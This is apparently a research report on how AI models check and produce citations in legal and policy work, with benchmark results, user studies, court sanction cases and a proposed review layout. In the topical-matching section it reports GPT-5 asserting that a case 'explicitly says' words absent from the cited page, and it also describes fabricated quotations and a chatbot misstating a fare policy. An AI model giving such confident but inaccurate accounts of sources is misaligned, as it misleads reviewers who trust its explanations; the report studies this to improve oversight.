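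Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning setting to high increased the share of citations to the wrong page of a court opinion that it caught from 48.5% to 59.8%, and it wrongly flagged slightly fewer sound citations. It still missed four in ten of the wrong-page citations even though it was given the page, so better access to databases would not solve the whole problem.

The answer key isn't perfect either. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample without seeing the key, and on average they agreed with it 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. Some wrong pages may support the claim by chance, so a model would be right to accept them.

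#### Topical matching

The models often accepted a page because it came from a case on the right subject. One court opinion cited a decision about casino financing for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number from 364, where the principle appears, to 371, which is about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and claimed that the case "explicitly says" something very similar, in words that do not appear on the page.

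GPT-5 gave an explanation of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A reviewer who read the explanation without opening the page would probably trust the citation more than if the model had only answered "yes".

In the data-sharing case, a model could likewise accept clause 4.1 as the source of the written consent requirement, because both concern sharing customer records.

Most of the wrong-page examples include a quotation. When GPT-5 missed one of these, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time. An ordinary text search could have flagged nearly all of these misses with very little computation. It could also have searched the rest of the decision and suggested page 364. The program would have to allow for brackets, since lawyers write "[I]t is the duty" when they change the case of a letter. Verma did not test a text search and a model together,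 so the size of the gain is unknown.

#### A stricter prompt

Verma instead tried a *page-grounded prompt*, which told the model to do three things:

1. Check that any quoted words appear in the text provided.
2. Judge whether this particular page supports the claim, and not whether the case is about the right subject.
3. Say that a page "expressly states" something only if those words or a close paraphrase are there.

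The prompt also included an example of a page that came from the right case but did not support the claim. The table shows results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Sound citations flagged | Wrong pages caught with the stricter prompt | Sound citations flagged with the stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
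| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |

Every model caught more wrong pages but also flagged more citations that were sound. GPT-5 improved by 10.5 points even on examples without a quotation, so the gain did not come only from checking quotations.

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more suspicious of all citations without making them more selective. This fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled. It doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.6, whose detection rate for wrong pages rose 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose only one. Developers should therefore test the prompt on the model they plan to use before accepting or rejecting it.

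### How many flags are real errors

Even a low rate of false alarms can produce many of them if most citations are sound. Take a document with 200 citations, of which 10 have the wrong pinpoint, and a checker with the rates of GPT-5.4 with reasoning:

Errors caught: 10 × 0.598 ≈ 6

Sound citations flagged: 190 × 0.131 ≈ 25

The checker flags 31 citations, and only 6 of them, about 19%, are wrong. In general, if p is the share of citations with an error, r is the recall and f is the share of sound citations that the checker flags, the share of flags that are real errors is:

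rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

If the same document had only one wrong pinpoint, this share would fall to about 2%. The table compares two models on the document with 10 errors, using their results on court opinions.

| Checker | Errors caught, out of 10 | Sound citations flagged, out of 190 | Share of flags that are errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 6 | 25 | 19% |
| The same with the stricter prompt | 7 | 37 | 16% |
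| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 8 | 32% |
| The same with the stricter prompt | 5 | 10 | 35% |

With the stricter prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 catches about one fewer error than GPT-5.4 does with the original prompt, but it raises less than half as many false alarms, an advantage that recall alone doesn't measure.

Checking 31 flagged citations is still much less work than checking all 200, but a reader may treat the other 169 as safe. Four of those are wrong, or about 2.4%, compared with 5% before the check, so passing the check only about halves the chance that a citation is wrong.

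These figures assume that the rates from Verma's test apply to the document. They cover only wrong pinpoints, so they don't apply to existence checks, which can be far more accurate when the database is complete.

### Citations to web pages

Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured support on a much larger scale in *Verified Misguidance*. They put 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, to ten models with web search. Their dataset, CITETRACE, has 761,495 citation pairs, each linking a passage of one or two sentences with the text of the web page it cites.

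A judge model rated each pair on a five-level scale. The sentences in the right-hand column are made-up examples that all cite clause 4.2.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Supported | The source supports every claim | "Clause 4.1 covers health records only if the customer has consented in writing." |
| 4. Amplified | The source supports the claim, but an important qualifier is missing | "Clause 4.1 covers health records only if the customer has consented." |
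| 3. Contradicted | The sentence reverses the source or removes its hedges | "Clause 4.1 covers health records." |
| 2. Misattributed | The source is only loosely related to the claim | "Vendors must store health records separately." |
| 1. Fabricated | The source supports nothing in the sentence | "Customers must pay within 30 days." |

"Fabricated" here describes the claim and not the source, because every page in the dataset exists.

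Seo and colleagues report that 30.6% of the citations distort their sources. This figure counts only the two lowest levels of the scale, where the source doesn't establish the claim at all, so it excludes a sentence that drops "in writing" and even one that reverses the rule. The researchers found few citations in the middle of the scale, but errors at those levels matter most in a summary of rules. The boundary between levels 4 and 3 is also unclear, since dropping "unless the customer has consented in writing" both omits a qualifier and makes the rule unconditional.

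All the ratings come from one small model, GPT-4o-mini. On a sample of 200 pairs, the researchers compared its fidelity ratings with the majority view of three people and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa was 0.858. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the judge and the people agreed about 93% of the time. That is good evidence for the overall rate but weaker evidence for the middle levels, because the researchers deliberately added only 20 examples of each to the sample.

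The differences between models are less certain. The rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9%, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of two Claude models in the study, had the lowest. For both Claude models, Seo and colleagues list "cited_text" as the field that supplied the cited sentence. Anthropic's software normally fills that field with words from the source, not from the answer. If the researchers used the field as listed, the judge compared the source with itself, and the low rates for Claude mean little.

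A checker may also be unable to open many citations. In the study, the researchers' software retrieved usable text for only 63.2% of the original citations. About a quarter of the failures were PDFs and office documents, which are common formats for rules. Other links were dead. One model cited a US government climate report, a real and authoritative source, at an address that had closed months earlier.

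A citation can also be accurate but point to the wrong kind of source. By the researchers' criteria, 27.1% of citations were to a type of source that did not suit the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question. In the data-sharing case, the agent might cite a colleague's guide to the policy on the company's internal website. The guide could support every word of the note without being a governing rule. A program can prevent this by accepting only citations to documents on a list that the company maintains.

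### Which steps need a person

Both legal benchmarks test only citations to court decisions. Verma excluded statutes and regulations, and Liu and colleagues altered only case citations, so neither benchmark measures the error rate of a checker that reads statutes or company policies.

Some steps in checking citations should be easier for a company policy than for court opinions. The company can give the checker every document, so a cited clause number that appears in none of them is strong evidence of an invented citation. Clause numbers also help the checker find the cited passage, whereas many free copies of court opinions lack page numbers. Judging whether a clause supports the claim that cites it may be harder when other provisions affect the clause.

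If the agent writes its citations in a fixed format, ordinary programs can do most of the work:

- extract the citations
- look up each document and clause
- compare names and version dates
- search for the quoted words
- open the cited clause

A program can do these checks in seconds and gives the same result each time, so a language model is needed only for irregular citations and unusual short names. The program should report "could not check" separately from "failed". Otherwise, a reader will mistake a missing record for an invented citation, as some models did.

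A person should make the final judgment on whether a clause supports the claim that cites it, at least for any citation the decision depends on. A model can help decide which citations to read first, but its approval is not a reason to skip one. The person should see the claim next to the full text of the clause, because the model's explanation may describe words that aren't there. When no record settles whether a provision is still in force, someone who knows the rules has to decide.

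The note to the manager cites only three provisions, so a person can compare each sentence with the clause it cites in a few minutes. For a brief with 1,000 citations, a reviewer has to use the flags to decide which citations get most of the reading time.

Of the four faulty notes described earlier, the pipeline would certainly stop the one with the invented clause 4.4, which fails the existence check. Text search would catch the note with "a vendor" if the agent had put the sentence in quotation marks. Otherwise, the pipeline would catch it only if the judge of support noticed the missing word. The note that omits clause 4.2 and the note that omits Standard 7.3 would pass all seven steps, because every citation in them is sound.

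## How reviewers use the summary, and how to lay it out for them

Only the manager can stop the two faulty notes that pass every automated check, and to do so they must open the rules and read beyond the quoted clause. Researchers have measured how often people look at sources and what helps them find mistakes, but mostly with members of the public and everyday questions.

### Whether people open the source

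In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States, about three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check AI output at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*).

Records of what people do show much less checking. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer. Some people saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. The researchers counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed its web address but didn't show whether the person read the page. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%, although 42% of people checked at least once. This is compatible with people reporting that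 they sometimes check, because someone who checks one answer in ten can honestly say so.

Layout changes what people look at. In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) asked 394 people to write a short essay on a disputed topic with a chatbot's help. Most saw sources as cards with a title, a website name and a snippet of text, in one of four layouts. People moved the mouse over the cards about 25 times on average when the cards were always visible below or beside the answer, but only four or five times when they had to open a list or point at a citation to see them. Some of that difference may come from the mouse crossing larger areas of the screen.

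People rarely clicked through to the source in any layout. They averaged between 0.32 and 0.85 clicks each, and most clicked on nothing. The layout that showed a preview when someone pointed at a citation had the fewest clicks per person, perhaps because the preview seemed to be enough. Many readers will therefore see only the snippet of the source. If the snippet for clause 4.1 stops at the end of that clause, they won't see clause 4.2.

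People look at evidence far more when they don't have to leave the page. In an experiment reported in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people each judged eight factual claims with help from an AI system. They could open two evidence documents in boxes next to the AI's verdict. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three opened none. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies, in which people clicked on links to outside sources 10% to 28% of the time.

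Placement may not explain the whole difference. The participants were told their job was to decide whether to rely on the AI, which is a strong hint to check it. Opening a box also doesn't prove someone read the text.

A written explanation reduced checking in the same experiment. Of the people who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who also saw a written explanation. A fluent paragraph about why the transfer is allowed could likewise make the manager less likely to read the clauses under it.

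### Trust in citations that nobody has checked

Citations make answers more convincing even when the citations are irrelevant. Ding and colleagues gave some people random citations taken from other participants' questions. They report that these raised trust compared with no citations, though less than relevant ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

The effect was small. By the researchers' statistics, the number of citations accounts for less than 1% of the variation in trust ratings. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The benefit of random citations seems to disappear once people check them. Answers whose random citations were checked scored 7.55 out of 10, about the same as answers without citations (7.73).

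Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found the same pattern in a much larger, preregistered experiment. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults answers from Google's AI search on nine topics. Links to references raised people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the links were valid, broken or invented. The increase was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics when each topic was analyzed separately, so it may not apply to every kind of question.

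The links had some benefit, because people who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the results. But the manager may be more confident in a note with three clause numbers than in one with none, whether or not the clauses support it. That makes an invented clause 4.4 more dangerous than the same claim without a number.

### Whether excerpts help people find errors

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a study at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested three kinds of support. In it, 162 people judged 15 AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had only an explanation by a second AI model.

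The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published averages. The share of answers that people accepted, a, includes right and wrong answers. The share they judged correctly, c, includes right answers they accepted and wrong ones they rejected. With 30% of the answers wrong, the share of wrong answers that people accepted is:

(a − c + 0.3) / 0.6

| Support | Seconds per answer | Judged correctly | Accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
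|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people made very different kinds of mistakes. Those with the AI explanation accepted nearly everything and missed more than half of the errors. Those with excerpts worked 28% faster than those with the full article and caught at least as many errors, but they rejected more right answers. A manager who rejects a right answer causes a delay, while one who misses an error could send out health records without consent.

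The explanations may have been unusually misleading, because the researchers asked the second model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that this model would check whether the answer was correct. This group also had no access to the article. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, where everyone could open the evidence, people followed wrong AI advice about 36% of the time, and adding an explanation did not significantly change that rate. Explanations therefore seem to do the most harm when people see them instead of the source.

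Irons and colleagues also left out responses from people who had hardly opened the support they were given, so their results show how well people check once they look, but not how many would look.

Irons and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with retrieved passages worked faster than people with the full text but missed more key information, a weakness that matters for rules. In their own experiment, excerpts did somewhat worse than the full article on answers that drew on several parts of the text, although the difference could be due to chance. They chose the excerpts by searching the article for words from the AI's answer, which would probably miss Standard 7.3. None of these experiments removed an exception and counted how many people noticed.

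### Trials with people who decide cases

None of the participants in these experiments were reviewers of policy cases. The closest evidence comes from the UK Home Office, which piloted two AI tools with asylum caseworkers between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, which can be 50 pages or longer. The other searches the department's notes on conditions in applicants' home countries and summarises what it finds.

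The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compared caseworkers who had an AI tool with others who didn't. Those with interview summaries spent 23 minutes (32%) less per case reviewing transcripts. Those with the policy search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. The caseworkers logged these times themselves, and each comparison group in the summary pilot had only 15 people.

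Before the pilot, technical specialists read every interview summary and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This protected applicants, but it means the pilot can't show whether caseworkers would have caught those faults. The Home Office found no effect on the quality of decisions in a sample of cases, but the caseworkers had seen only summaries that passed this check. A test could put the faulty summaries into practice cases and count how many people notice the faults.

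The interview summaries had no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said they saved little time as a result. In a survey with 26 responses, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. The policy search tool did give references, and its users said it provided enough information and references for 82% of queries.

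Both tools have since moved towards wider use. The Home Office's *Asylum* (2025), a minister's written answer to Parliament, reported in November that every asylum decision-maker could use the policy search tool and that a full rollout of the summaries would follow in the new year. The minister said in another answer, the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), that caseworkers can't use the summary tool to decide a claim. However, a legal opinion reported by EIN, a UK immigration law website, points out that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than organise the sources. Caseworkers can therefore still base a decision on text the model wrote, even if they make every decision themselves.

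### Three reviews that failed

*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a personal injury case in Louisiana in which a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft that a lawyer had written with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited decisions or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course.

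The first check worked, but the lawyer treated the correction as if it had passed the same check. If the manager sends back a note because clause 4.2 is misquoted, the agent may fix that sentence but change another. The new version therefore needs every check again, including a comparison with the policy.

In Illinois, several lawyers had the chance to catch an invented case, and none did. Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions* describes *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, in which a partner at a firm of about 440 lawyers used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She told the court she knew other partners would review her work, and they did. The lead lawyer said he did not consider checking the cases part of his final review. He also argued that only one of the 58 cited cases was at fault, but the other side found 14 places where cases did not support the brief's claims. In December 2025, the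 court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer $10,000.

The firm's policy required anyone who used AI to review its output meticulously, so the reviewers could assume that the drafter had done so, while she could assume that they would catch what she missed. Similarly, in the data-sharing case, the security officer might approve the storage believing that the manager had checked the consents, and the manager might take that approval as a sign that everything was in order. A company should state who compares each provision with its source.

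In the third case, a customer named Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website in November 2022 about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if he had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the reduction, which Air Canada refused.

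In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected this argument because it saw no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a website against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and awarded Moffatt $812.02, including interest and fees. The chatbot's answer contradicted the rule but linked to the page that stated it, and the link did not prevent the mistake. It is unclear whether Moffatt opened the link, or whether the chatbot used a language model.

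A professional reviewer usually has a greater duty to check than a customer does, but the agent that writes the note should still state a decisive exception in the note rather than only link to it. The airline made a related mistake in its defence when it relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy. The tribunal held that it was not enough "to assert that a contract says something without actually providing the contract."

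### A note for the data-sharing case

The following note gives the manager everything the decision depends on. The version dates, the register and the vendor's contract are invented.

May staff send this batch to the vendor, which will store it outside the region? The batch includes health records, and the vendor is on the approved list.

| Data Sharing Policy, version of 2 March 2026 | Security Standard, version of 15 January 2026 |
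|---|---|
| 4.1: "Staff may share customer records with an approved vendor." (link) | 7.3: "No customer record may be stored outside the region without the security officer's approval." (link) |
| Exception, 4.2: "Clause 4.1 does not apply to health records, unless the customer has consented in writing." (link) | Exceptions to 7.3: none found |

Searched: The agent read both documents in full. It searched the customer files for written consents and the security officer's register for an approval, and found neither. It did not read the vendor's contract.

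Recommendation: Not yet. Every record needs the security officer's approval first. The health records also need each customer's written consent.

No study has tested this layout as a whole. The table lists the failure each field addresses and the support for it.

| Field | Failure it addresses | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The question and the facts | Rules chosen for a different case, such as a batch without health records | Reasoning only |
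| Each provision in full | Paraphrase drift and quotations that stop too early | Indirect evidence: Irons and colleagues found that people caught more errors with excerpts than with an AI explanation |
| Document, clause, version date and link | Invented clauses and outdated rules | Reasoning, plus complaints from Home Office caseworkers about missing references |
| Exceptions directly under their rule | Silent scope omission | Indirect evidence: Warren and colleagues found that most people open evidence on the same page |
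| Conflicting provisions side by side | Quoting one provision without the one that changes the answer | Reasoning only |
| What the agent searched and did not read | Provisions in documents that the agent never opened | Reasoning only |
| A separate recommendation | Approval of the agent's conclusion without reading the rules | Indirect evidence: Irons and colleagues found that people with only an AI explanation accepted more wrong answers |

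Software should copy the provisions into the note and require an entry under every rule, even if the entry is "none found". An agent that overlooked clause 4.2 would then have to write "Exceptions to 4.1: none found", which is false. In the study of clinical notes, the judge models were much better at catching false statements than omissions.

The list of what the agent did not read gives the manager something specific to ask about, so it is probably more useful than a general warning or a confidence score. People surveyed by Kelley and colleagues disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and responded better to advice to check the results. Li and Aral found that coloured highlighting of uncertain text lowered trust in the whole answer, even when it also marked text the model was confident about. Distrusting the whole note doesn't help a manager decide which parts to check.

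Where to put the recommendation is harder to settle. A manager with 40 requests to process may want the answer first, but a manager who reads "Transfer allowed" first may only skim the clauses. Warren and colleagues describe a technique called *cognitive forcing*, in which people record their own decision before they see the AI's. The software could hide the recommendation until the manager has chosen "yes", "no" or "not yet". This would add a step to every case, so a company might use it only for transfers that are hard to undo. For routine requests, placing the recommendation after the provisions is a quicker compromise, although none of these studies compared the two positions.

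### Whether anyone will read a longer note

Length is a reasonable concern, since people use summaries to avoid reading the documents, and a manager who ignores links may also ignore a long note. This note has about 150 words, and the three provisions take up only 38 of them. Cutting clause 4.2 would save 15 words but change the decision.

Real provisions are often much longer. Article 9 of the GDPR lists exceptions to its ban on processing health data, and printing them all in a note would make the relevant one hard to find. The agent should quote fewer provisions, each with all its conditions. For a request based on consent, it would print the prohibition and the consent exception, including the limit on that exception. It would add one line saying it left out the other exceptions because they do not fit the facts.

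Another way to shorten the note is to show an overview and let readers open the details. The browser extension in *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2026) shows a coloured rating first, then a dashboard, then a chat that cites the policy on request. Users liked both the overview and the chance to ask for more, but the study did not measure whether they made better decisions. The paper also cites mixed results from earlier attempts to shorten privacy policies. Highlighting critical practices can make readers more aware of them, but removing familiar facts to make room can reduce awareness overall.

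Layers suit material that can't change the answer, such as the clause on paper archives or the full text of both documents. Clause 4.2 and Standard 7.3 should be visible from the start, because the manager wouldn't open a layer to look for them without already suspecting that something was missing.
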